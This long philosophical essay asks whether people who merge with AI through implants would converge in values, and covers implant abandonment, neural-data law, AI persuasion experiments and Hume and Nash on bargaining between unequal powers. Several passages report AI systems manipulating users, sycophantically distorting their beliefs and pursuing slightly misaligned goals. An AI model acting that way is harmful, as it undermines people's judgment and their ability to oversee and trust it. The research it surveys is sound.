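Suppose that moral views are points on a flat plain and that each step of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so after n steps the square of a walker's distance from the start averages n. For two independent walkers, the square of the distance between them averages n + n, so they are typically

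√(2n)

units apart.

| Steps each has taken | Typical distance from the start | Typical distance from each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 141 |

If people today have taken only a step or two, their closeness is poor evidence that they would stay close.

However, the picture assumes most of what is in dispute. The walkers don't talk to each other, no direction attracts them, their steps never get shorter, and the plain has no edge. Suppose instead that at each step something draws every walker 1 per cent of the way back towards the same spot. Two walkers would then settle at about 10 units apart and get no further from each other. A true morality that careful thinkers could detect might act like this, and so might an inborn human aversion to pain.

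Conversation could also limit how far minds drift apart. If two walkers took nine out of ten steps together, perhaps because they heard the same arguments, they would typically be 45 units apart after 10,000 steps instead of 141. If they took every step together, they would never separate, but they would still end up about 100 units from where they started, and there would be no reason to think that was the right place.

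Self-modification could move people's values further apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some people to remain human, others to enhance their bodies, and others to upload themselves and take on any of a million forms, with different AI systems advising them. Two sisters who agree about almost everything might stop agreeing if one joined a shared mind and the other gave herself a body in which she never felt lonely, because they would no longer reason from the same needs.

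### Would a true morality bring people together?

Moral realism gives some reason to expect enhanced minds to converge, but perhaps only in their beliefs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there is a correct moral view, it would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right necessarily gives a person some motive to do it. If it does, people might avoid finding out what they ought to do, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they could all accept the correct moral view without acting on it.

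If there are no moral truths, people's values are less likely to converge. Anti-realists can still say that each person should follow the values she would have after ideal reflection. But she would have to choose how to reflect, which intuitions to trust and how much to let the process change her views, and other people might choose differently. Even two people who came to believe in maximising happiness would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

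People might also refuse to adopt the values of their wiser selves. Suppose a man is buying his partner a birthday present and suspects that after ages of ethical reflection he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would return the present. They suspect most people would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views much as they are, or see their idealised self as undesirably alien.

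Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than people usually assume that humans would agree with each other while aliens and AI systems disagreed with them. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to one precise ideal. Only something in the world itself could do that, such as very strong arguments or a goodness that any being with experiences can feel, and it would probably lead other kinds of mind to the same ideal. If they are right, the residents who had changed themselves most might not be the hardest to agree with, because anything strong enough to bring the farmers to agreement might also persuade the shared mind.

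These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. He had once put it at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, then raised it to nearly 10 per cent and later settled on 5 to 10 per cent, partly because people who never agree might still trade with one another. The figure is an average over possible futures, not the chance that values will converge. A 5 per cent average could mean a one-in-twenty chance of the best future and otherwise nothing of value, or the certainty of a future one-twentieth as good.

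MacAskill defines a "mostly-great future" as one that achieves at least half the value of a future that went exceptionally well, which is a very high standard. People who could never agree on what to do with a galaxy might still agree on a water plan. Arguments for divergence therefore count much more strongly against complete agreement than against the limited agreement people need to live in peace.

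### Carlsmith on values that differ slightly

Small differences might still matter a great deal if one person had unlimited power. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so an AI whose goals were almost right could create a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Writers on AI risk use the term "paperclipper" for a machine that would fill the universe with something as pointless as paperclips.

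The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks whether the same argument applies to people:

1. If a being with enough power pursues values slightly different from yours as hard as it can, the result will be almost worthless to you.
2. Other people's values differ slightly from yours, and would still differ after reflection.
3. Almost anyone else with enough power would therefore create a future that was almost worthless to you.

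Carlsmith supports the second step by noting that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or happy lives inside a simulation, which are among Yudkowsky's examples of disaster. He also imagines utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree slightly about the best kind. One would fill the galaxies with "hedonium-1", matter arranged to produce her favourite pleasure, and another with "hedonium-2", and each might see the other as a paperclipper.

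A person's own values shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love. By the same argument, she should distrust her future self as well as other people, and only the person she is at this exact moment would be fit to rule.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He says the argument for fragile values isn't "airtight", that its premises are questionable in many ways, and that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. He also mentions the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples each remove one whole component of human value. A face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but programs that learn to draw faces rarely leave out the nose.

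Suppose two people score every possible future, their scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If one picks a future m standard deviations above average on his scale, the other should expect it to be 0.9m standard deviations above average on hers, however large m is. For the first step to hold, and for her to get almost nothing, the correlation has to break down among extreme futures. That may happen in some cases, such as the farmer's bliss and her orchard, but Carlsmith says that people who make the argument need to explain much more fully when and why it would.

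He thinks much of the horror comes from imagining anyone as dictator of the universe. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because nobody had that much power. The argument is therefore less worrying for the town as long as no resident can remake the whole valley. If merging gave one of them that power, even a small difference in values could become dangerous.

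### Alike without being persuaded

People could also come to hold similar values without reasoning their way to them. If millions of people think with the help of the same few AI models, they might pick up the models' tendencies.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how varied those habits are. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that had many possible good answers, and chose 100 for close study. They had more than 70 language models answer each of the 100 requests 50 times, and they describe 25 of the models in detail. They then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

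When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced identical mottos for a page about wealth and self-help. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the effect. Two answers about time will resemble each other because they share a topic, so a score of 0.8 looks more striking than it should when compared with random pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that between 20 and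 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect survived this fairer comparison.

They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, but the models also produced many rarer images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the instructions alone made the models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind effect is real. Nobody in either study asked a comparable group of people for metaphors, and people might also choose the river very often.

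Experiments on people's own work have had mixed results. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had nearly 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. In a larger experiment, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people different numbers of AI-generated ideas among human ones before asking for their own. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse but didn't make individual ideas more creative. The effect may depend largely on whether people see many different suggestions or variations on one.

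None of this research measures values. Someone may borrow a metaphor from a chatbot without changing her view of what makes life worth living. But advice about a divorce or a child's education conveys more of a moral outlook than a metaphor does, and a person with an implant might ask for such advice dozens of times a day.

This sameness might make the town more peaceful, but it would make agreement weaker evidence of truth. Suppose that 101 residents each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a moral question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all repeat one adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. People might still trust the second result more because the vote would be unanimous.

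### Judging a change that alters one's values

A person considering a merger has to judge it by values that it may change. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls choices like this transformative in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but becoming vampires may have changed what they find wonderful. You can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and you can't tell whether to judge it by your present tastes or by the ones you would acquire.

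Paul suggests that a person can rationally choose such a change to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. But this reason applies to almost any unfamiliar life, and it is weaker when nobody can undo the change.

Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Take the schoolteacher whose daughter belongs to the shared mind. Suppose she now scores staying out at 8 and joining at 2, but would score joining at 9 once she had joined. Let w be the weight she gives her present values, with the rest going to her future ones. Joining then scores

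2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

Staying out scores 8, since her values wouldn't change. She should join only if w is less than one-seventh.

Now suppose the shared mind can adjust newcomers so that they score membership at 100. Joining then scores 100 − 98w, and she should join unless her present values get at least about 94 per cent of the weight. A rule that counts a future self's enthusiasm can reward whoever is best at producing it. Pettigrew's supporters could refuse to count values a device had installed, but they would then need a way to distinguish those from values a person had reached by thinking.

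Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests testing whether someone could explain each new value to the teacher in steps that she would accept as she is now. If so, the change would look more like learning than manipulation. But some good changes might fail this test. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Yudkowsky asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects that something about a very good future would horrify people today.

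The teacher's horror before joining is therefore as poor a guide as her praise afterwards would be. She might learn more from people who had joined, left and kept their memories of both lives. But they could have trouble remembering what it was like to think with a thousand brains once they were back to using one.

### What would count as evidence?

If everyone in a town came to hold the same values over twenty years, the most useful way to learn how it happened would be to follow and compare people who started with opposed values and used different AI advisers.

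| What the observer finds | What it favours |
|---|---|
| People with opposed starting points and unrelated advisers reach the same conclusions, and keep them when they stop using the advisers and hear the best objections | Reasoned agreement |
| People settle their arguments about facts, but their ultimate aims stay as far apart as before or move further apart, especially after they modify themselves in different ways | Divergence |
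| Users of one system agree with each other but not with users of another, and their values shift after a software update | Imposed sameness |

The observer would have to measure ultimate aims directly, because people might all vote for the same hospital but have different reasons, as the hedonist and the preference theorist did in the case of the farmer's arthritis. Asking questions to which those reasons would lead to different answers would help, such as whether people would accept a life of bliss without any projects. Private answers would be more informative than public ones, since people who need their neighbours' goodwill may hide what they think.

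It might be hard to find AI advisers that are independent of one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may give similar answers because the companies share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote. If so, two residents with implants from rival companies could reach the same conclusion about the shared mind after consulting what is in effect much the same adviser.

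## Who controls the machine part of a merged person?

If an AI system helps six thousand people think, the company behind it could change their values with a single update, intentionally or not. Whoever makes or runs the machine part of a merged person may be able to withdraw it, read what passes through it, or shape what the person believes and wants. Different parties can hold these powers. A surgeon can remove an implant without seeing any of its data, and an AI company can supply advice through an implant without being able to switch the implant off.

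### Withdrawing a device that someone depends on

Some people have already lost the use of an implant because its maker failed or moved on to other products. The Argus II, a retinal implant, gave some blind people a crude form of sight by turning images into electrical pulses for the brain to interpret. US regulators approved it in 2013, and more than 350 people worldwide received one, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. Its maker, Second Sight, had money troubles and began to phase it out in 2019, then sped up the phase-out in 2022 while planning to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants.

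The device can fail suddenly. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when she heard a few beeps while changing trains in New York, and the patches of light and dark it had shown her vanished, Science Friday reports. Faults became much harder to fix once Second Sight stopped making repairs. When another user's video processor shattered in November 2020, he had to ask other people for a refurbished one, according to Fierce Biotech. The company said it still had a limited number of external parts and offered "virtual support" to doctors. Users could either keep an ageing device in the eye until it stopped working or have surgeons remove it.

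Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, lost a working device. In 2010 she received an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, as one of 15 people in a trial by the company NeuroVista. She told researchers that it became "as dependable as time itself", and she came to believe that she and the device were one, according to the Star-Telegram. Then NeuroVista went bankrupt and ended the trial. The implant's battery would last only three years, so surgeons had to remove it. Al-Sibai reports in *Doctors Remove Woman’s Brain Implant Against Her Will* that they did so two years after she received it, and that she was devastated.

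The doctors had a reasonable case for removing the implant, since a dead device in the skull brings risks and no benefit. The company made the more serious mistake earlier, when it gave people something they might come to depend on without setting aside money to maintain it. Other companies have made the same mistake. Liam Drew reported in *Abandoned*, a 2022 article in Nature, that a maker of implants for cluster headaches closed in 2019 and left more than 700 users without support. One of them, an electrical engineer, kept his device working by repairing its external parts.

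These cases show that people can come to depend on an implant within a couple of years, and even regard it as part of themselves. The companies ran out of money; they made no threats and had nothing to gain from their users' distress. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg finds the Argus II affair unsurprising, because makers of other "smart" products also end support and leave customers with something that no longer works.

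A closer merger would make the withdrawal of a company's support more harmful, but perhaps less likely. Argus II users returned to a blindness they had lived with before. Someone whose memories ran partly on a company's computers might have no earlier condition to return to. But a company with a million customers would be worth buying even if it went bankrupt, and a new owner would have a strong reason to keep them connected.

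A financially healthy company can also profit from its power to withdraw a device, even if it never withdraws one. Suppose a rival offers the same service for $1,000 a year, but switching would require a $50,000 operation. Spread over ten years, the operation adds $5,000 a year to the rival's price. The woman's current supplier can therefore charge her almost $6,000 a year before she would save money by leaving. If leaving also meant losing skills or memories, the supplier could charge even more.

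### What implants could read in late 2026

Neuralink's implant mainly reads brain activity associated with intended movement. The company announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants, and it had more than 30 by November. Its new trial is open to some people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the trial will test whether the device makes them more independent and whether it is safe and reliable over the long term. Silverman points out that permission to run the trial doesn't allow Neuralink to sell the implant.

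About a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Most have paralysis and use the device to move a cursor or a robotic arm, or to communicate. Neuralink is also working with people who have lost the ability to speak. A device that decodes attempted speech would reveal much more about its user than one that decodes cursor direction.

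Recordings may also become more revealing after a company has made them. In October 2026 Neuralink described software that it had trained on 50,000 hours of brain data, nearly six years of continuous recording. The data was unlabelled, meaning that nobody had to note what the subject was trying to do at each moment. The software worked for weeks without recalibration and helped a user reach 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink calls a record, though it is about a ninth of what Musk considers the human limit of 100. If old recordings can improve new software, a company has a reason to keep them all, and its users can't know what later software will find in them.

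Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface company, is at an earlier stage. It plans to use ultrasound and avoid implants in brain tissue, according to a company post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). It has not said publicly which medical or commercial uses it intends. A rival, Bridge Neurotech, is developing a wearable device based on similar research. The device bounces ultrasound off moving red blood cells to measure blood flow, which follows the activity of nearby neurons. This measures brain activity less directly than electrodes do, but if it worked well enough without surgery, companies could read brain activity in far more than a hundred people.

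OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and, according to its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), will collaborate with the company on "scientific foundation models", large AI models for research. OpenAI also says that Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity", but doesn't say how much it invested. TechInformed cites press reports that the whole funding round came to about $250 million and valued Merge Labs at roughly $850 million, but these figures don't reveal the size of OpenAI's stake. Even a small stake could matter if OpenAI's models became the standard way to interpret what the device records.

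An investor doesn't automatically get access to brain data. OpenAI's investment fund has also put money into Coherence Neuro, whose coin-sized implant is meant to detect brain tumours and slow their growth with electrical pulses. Surgeons have tested it in three patients for about half an hour each. Coherence's chief executive, Ben Woodington, says nothing in the company's agreements would give OpenAI any of Coherence's brain or health data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026). But patients have to rely on the company's word, and the two companies could agree to different terms later.

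### Laws on neural data

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, adopted in November 2025. Governments may turn this advice into law, but the recommendation itself doesn't bind any company.

Chile has gone further, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then bought an EEG headset from the US company Emotiv. He found that Emotiv stored his recordings on its own servers and that he couldn't export them without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The case shows that a court can protect a person's neural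 data against a foreign company, although the order concerned only Girardi and Emotiv.

In the United States, Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California has no such condition, but it generally lets people restrict the use of their data instead of requiring companies to ask first. California's law also excludes anything a company infers from other sources, such as a person's typing.

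None of these laws has special rules for a company that both records brain activity and supplies the AI model. California's law could apply to such a company if it was large enough and handled Californians' neural data. That would help a woman who wanted to stop the company from selling her recordings. But if software turned her brain signals into a sentence and sent it to a chatbot, it is much less clear whether the chatbot's conclusions about her would count as neural data. The law also doesn't restrict what the chatbot tells her.

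State privacy laws also mostly exempt clinical research, which has its own rules, so the people in Neuralink's trials depend more on medical regulators and consent forms than on California's new protection. Those safeguards may be adequate for a few dozen patients under medical supervision, but they would not help healthy customers who bought a similar device in a shop.

### When the device has to guess

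OpenAI expects interfaces like Merge Labs' to need AI that can "interpret intent" from weak and noisy signals. Interpreting a noisy signal involves guessing, and the guess depends partly on the probabilities the AI model assigns to what people might say.

Suppose someone asks a woman a yes-or-no question, and her device detects the answer she has in mind correctly 70 per cent of the time. The model has learned that 90 per cent of people like her answer yes. If the device detects a no, the probability that she really means no is

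(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21.

A model designed to be right as often as possible will answer yes for her. It will also answer yes if the device detects a yes, so it will give the same answer whatever she thinks. With a device that is 95 per cent accurate, the probability rises to 0.68, and the model will correctly report most of her refusals. A poor signal therefore does the most harm to people with unusual opinions. A good system would check with her when its confidence was low, though this would slow the conversation.

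Bradford Smith, a Neuralink participant with ALS who can't speak, has faced a similar trade-off. He has used Grok, from another of Musk's companies, to help draft replies to people online. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* asks how far those replies are really his, and notes that one was full of the dashes that chatbots favour. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, said AI could make brain-computer interfaces much faster, but with a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Nobody has shown that Grok changed Smith's opinions, and he can presumably reject a draft he dislikes. But corrections take him longer than they would take someone who can type, so he has more reason to accept a draft that is nearly right.

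### Experiments on AI and people's opinions

Accepting a machine's words can change what people believe. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text for or against social media. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, the opinions of people who had an assistant had also moved towards the view in its suggestions.

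Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect. This suggests that warnings may not protect merged people from a biased machine part.

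Chatbots designed to persuade can have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model further to persuade could raise its effect by as much as half, whereas tailoring arguments to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

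In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The AI did better than champion debaters, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting any differently.

These experiments show that AI can change opinions, but they are a limited guide to merger. Participants used a screen, usually for a short time, and often discussed subjects they may not have cared about much. None of the studies tested whether AI could change what a person ultimately wants from life, such as whether the schoolteacher values closeness to her daughter above a private mind. Years of exposure might have a larger effect, or people might learn to resist. A person can reread a suggestion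 on a screen and ask who wrote it, but an implant could weaken or remove that defence if its suggestions arrived in the same way as her own thoughts.

Small effects can still give an operator considerable power over a group. If the company in the town by the reservoir persuaded one in twenty of the 6,000 residents with implants to change their vote on the water plan, it would shift 300 votes. No resident would have much reason to suspect anything, since 19 out of 20 would vote as they had meant to.

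### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to see how often people hand over their judgment when nobody has asked them to, which laboratory studies can't show. They used AI to classify the conversations by three risks: that the user would end up with false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her own values. For example, a user might ask whether her partner was manipulative, accept a confident yes, and then send him, word for word, a message Claude had written.

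Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 could have led to false beliefs, one in 2,100 to distorted value judgments, and one in 6,000 to distorted actions. Milder cases were much more common. These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers mostly couldn't see what people did afterwards. They also cover only one company's product.

Rare events become frequent if people use AI constantly. At 30 conversations a day, a person with an implant would average one conversation with a severe risk of false belief about every 43 days, if the rate stayed the same. The town's 6,000 implanted residents would have nearly 140 such conversations a day. The number would vary from person to person, because severe cases were more common in conversations about personal matters, such as relationships, and when the user seemed vulnerable. Someone who used an implant mainly to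 write software might go years without one, while a lonely person might have several in a week.

Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Their ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that they had acted on distorted value judgments or sent messages they later regretted, but users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. A company that trained its AI to please users might therefore make it more disempowering without meaning to.

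### What recipients say they gained

Implant recipients mostly describe their devices as giving them power. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, spent eight years after a 2016 accident operating a computer by tapping it with a stick held in his mouth. He told Vance that he felt he only used up resources and gave "nothing out". He wanted to play video games again, and he liked the idea of becoming a cyborg and helping later patients. Being first meant getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make, but he worried about the surgery mainly because his mother would suffer if it went wrong.

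Smith said that Neuralink had given him "freedom, hope, and faster communication", according to Engadget. Being able to communicate at all matters far more to him than whether an AI polishes some of his sentences. Another recipient, Alex, used his implant to control a robotic arm in 2025. Even Leggett's story is evidence that implants help the people who have them. Her device had let her live with less fear of the next seizure, and she suffered when surgeons removed it.

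These accounts deserve a lot of weight because the recipients are describing changes in their own daily lives, although volunteers for brain surgery are likely to be more hopeful than most people, and companies and journalists prefer to publicise successes. The accounts also show that independence can be partial. Before his implant, Arbaugh depended on his family for most things. Afterwards he could do more without them, but he relied on engineers he hadn't chosen. When some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain in 2024 and his control of the cursor got worse, Neuralink restored it by changing the software.

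Healthy people who can already speak and type may gain less from a faster cursor, but they would give a company much the same opportunity to read their brains. The accounts of paralysed people therefore support letting them choose an implant more strongly than they support implants for everyone.

### What ownership, open standards and guaranteed support would change

Law could give merged people more control, for example by making them the owners of their devices, requiring companies to publish the technical standards that would let other suppliers take over, or guaranteeing repairs if a maker fails.

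| | Withdrawal | Reading | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company can't demand the device back, but it can stop supporting it | Little changes unless the user also controls the recordings | Little changes if the company still runs the AI model |
| Open standards | Another company can supply parts and software | The user can choose a supplier that stores less, or process signals on her own computer | The user can switch AI models or compare their advice |
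| Guaranteed support | Repairs continue after the maker fails | Little changes | Little changes |

Ownership alone would not have let Leggett keep using her implant for long. If the battery lasted three years and surgeons removed the implant after two, she would have gained about one more year. After that, she would have needed someone to make a new battery and a surgeon willing to fit it. Ownership would matter more for a device that needed only electricity and ran all its software inside the user's head.

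Guaranteed support would address what happened to her and to the Argus II users, but it is expensive for small groups. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to keep a few engineers, a stock of parts and a telephone line. For 350 users, that is about $5,700 each per year, or $114,000 each over twenty years. For 35,000 users, it is $57 each per year. A regulator could make companies pay into a common fund before they began a trial, so that successful companies paid to support the users of failed ones. This would make some trials too expensive to run, and patients would lose the chance to try a device at all. A shorter guarantee, with a clear warning about when it ends, might be a fair compromise for experimental implants.

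Open standards would do the most to weaken a company's power. A user could keep the electrodes in her brain and replace the software that reads them, or connect the same implant to another AI model. A company that owned both the implant and the model would then have much less control over her. But a published standard won't produce a second supplier if only 350 people need one, and every new connection gives intruders another way in. The maker might also have a good medical reason to refuse some software, since a faulty program that stimulated the brain could cause a seizure.

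None of these measures would reliably protect people against influence they enjoy. If users prefer an AI that confirms their suspicions and decides things for them, they may use their freedom to switch to pick the model that does this best. Independent testers could measure how much each model changes its users' opinions and publish the results, as regulators do with the side effects of medicines. The testers would still have to decide which changes count as harm, because a good adviser also changes people's minds.

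## Can fair terms hold between beings of unequal power?

Open standards and guaranteed repairs would protect people with implants only as long as somebody could make the company obey the law. Merging with machines might make one party so strong that nobody could enforce the law against it. In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that justice would bind such a party. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity. But people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever people wanted.

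Hume thought that people keep rules of justice because the rules are useful, and he tested this by imagining situations in which they would be useless. If everything were abundant, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, so that each was "a second self" to the rest, they would need no promises or fences. After a shipwreck, people would grab whatever could save them, and nobody would call it a crime. He concluded that justice is useful only where goods are moderately scarce, people are somewhat selfish, and nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

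Merging could change any of these conditions. The members of the town's shared mind may already be second selves to one another and need no property among themselves. A very rich merged society might share water as freely as people now share air. In both cases justice would lapse because people would have nothing left to quarrel about. Great inequality is more worrying, because the quarrel over the reservoir would continue and the stronger side could win it without agreeing to any rules.

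The American philosopher John Rawls built on Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called them the circumstances of justice. In these circumstances, people share a territory, goods are moderately scarce, and different plans of life lead people to make competing claims. People also have roughly similar powers of body and mind, or at least none of them can dominate the rest.

That rough equality depends on facts about human bodies. Thomas Hobbes pointed out a century before Hume that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or joining with others. The strongest person still has to sleep, and eats food that other people grow. An uploaded mind might keep copies of itself in a hundred buildings and think far faster than anyone plotting against it. It could also make copies to do the work it once needed other people for. Its neighbours could then no longer hurt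 it by attacking it or refusing to help.

Hume thought that only humanity, not justice, would protect creatures much weaker than us. His own examples are a warning that this protection can fail. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine that they held this kind of power, and to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

### Claims that do not depend on strength

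One can accept Hume's explanation of why people obey rules of justice but deny that he explained who is owed justice. Allen Buchanan drew this distinction in a 1990 article, "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice". If justice is a form of reciprocity, a person has claims on others only because she can contribute to their cooperation or harm them. On a subject-centred view, her claims come from facts about her, such as her needs or her ability to act on reasons, so a farmer who has a stroke and can no longer work or fight is still owed everything she was owed before.

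Buchanan also argued in the 1990s that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people organise their cooperation. If the town council met by direct link between implants, the unmerged farmers would be unable to contribute, though they would have managed well in a hall. A theory that starts from who contributes gives no grounds for criticising the decision that left the farmers unable to do so.

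In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objects that theories that base justice on mutual advantage between rough equals leave out people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries, and animals, or treat them as an afterthought. She starts instead from ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, including bodily health, ties to other people and some control over one's surroundings, and argues that a just society gives everybody enough of each. She also thinks people cooperate partly out of compassion and a love of justice, so a theory of justice doesn't have to appeal only to their own advantage.

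Rawls's theory is harder to classify. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own circumstances and characteristics, so strength gives nobody an advantage. Someone who might turn out to be either a farmer or a member of the shared mind has good reason to protect the farmers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls contends that the parties would choose principles that first guarantee everyone equal basic rights and liberties. But if justice arises only among people who are roughly equal in power, a very strong mind could say it had no reason to take part. Rawls's followers can answer by dropping that condition, since he also held that people with the capacities to form a view of the good and to have a sense of justice are entitled to justice, and the farmers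 have both.

The subject-centred view is the more convincing account of right and wrong, because robbing someone doesn't become fair once she is too weak to object. But it doesn't predict what strong beings will do. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5 per cent, that would earn $800 billion a year, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. These figures are a reason not to count on the generosity of the powerful. But if the shared mind became a thousand times richer than the farmers, even a stingy gift could keep them comfortable.

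### Dividing a hundred units

If goodwill fails, the farmers have to bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational bargainers would agree on. Suppose the shared mind and the farmers can create benefits worth 100 units by signing a water plan, and each side's welfare rises in proportion to the units it gets. Without a plan, the shared mind would get a fallback of *a* units and the farmers a fallback of *b*.

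Nash assumed that the agreement would waste nothing and would treat parties in identical positions identically. He also assumed that it wouldn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's welfare, or on options that nobody would have chosen anyway. He proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the shared mind gets *x*, that product is

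(x − a)(100 − x − b).

Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so both sides gain the same amount, and

x = 50 + (a − b)/2.

Each side gets half the total, plus half the difference between its own fallback and the other side's.

| Shared mind's fallback | Farmers' fallback | Shared mind gets | Farmers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
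| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the shared mind can get 80 alone, so the farmers' signature adds only 20, which the two sides split. In the third row, the signature adds nothing. The farmers are in the position of Hume's creatures, although the shared mind may feel no hostility towards them.

Neediness can also weaken a bargainer. If the farmers valued their first units of water much more than later ones, so that their welfare rose with the square root of what they received, they would get only about 33 units even if both fallbacks were zero. They would accept less because they were more afraid of getting nothing.

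Nash's rule describes what prudent bargainers would accept, and it takes their fallbacks as given. If the shared mind could get 80 alone because it had built its own dam, some people would call a split of 90 and 10 fair, but few would if it had seized the dam. Under the rule, a law could help the farmers by changing either side's fallback. A second well that gave the farmers a fallback of 10 would raise their share from 10 to 15. Capping the shared mind's fallback at 40 instead would raise their share to 30.

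But fallbacks change. Suppose the two sides agreed on 50 each when they were equally strong, and the shared mind's fallback later rose to 80. It would gain 30 units by breaking the agreement, and could then offer the farmers a new one that gave it 90. A modus vivendi has this weakness whenever one side is growing faster than the other.

### Trading without agreeing

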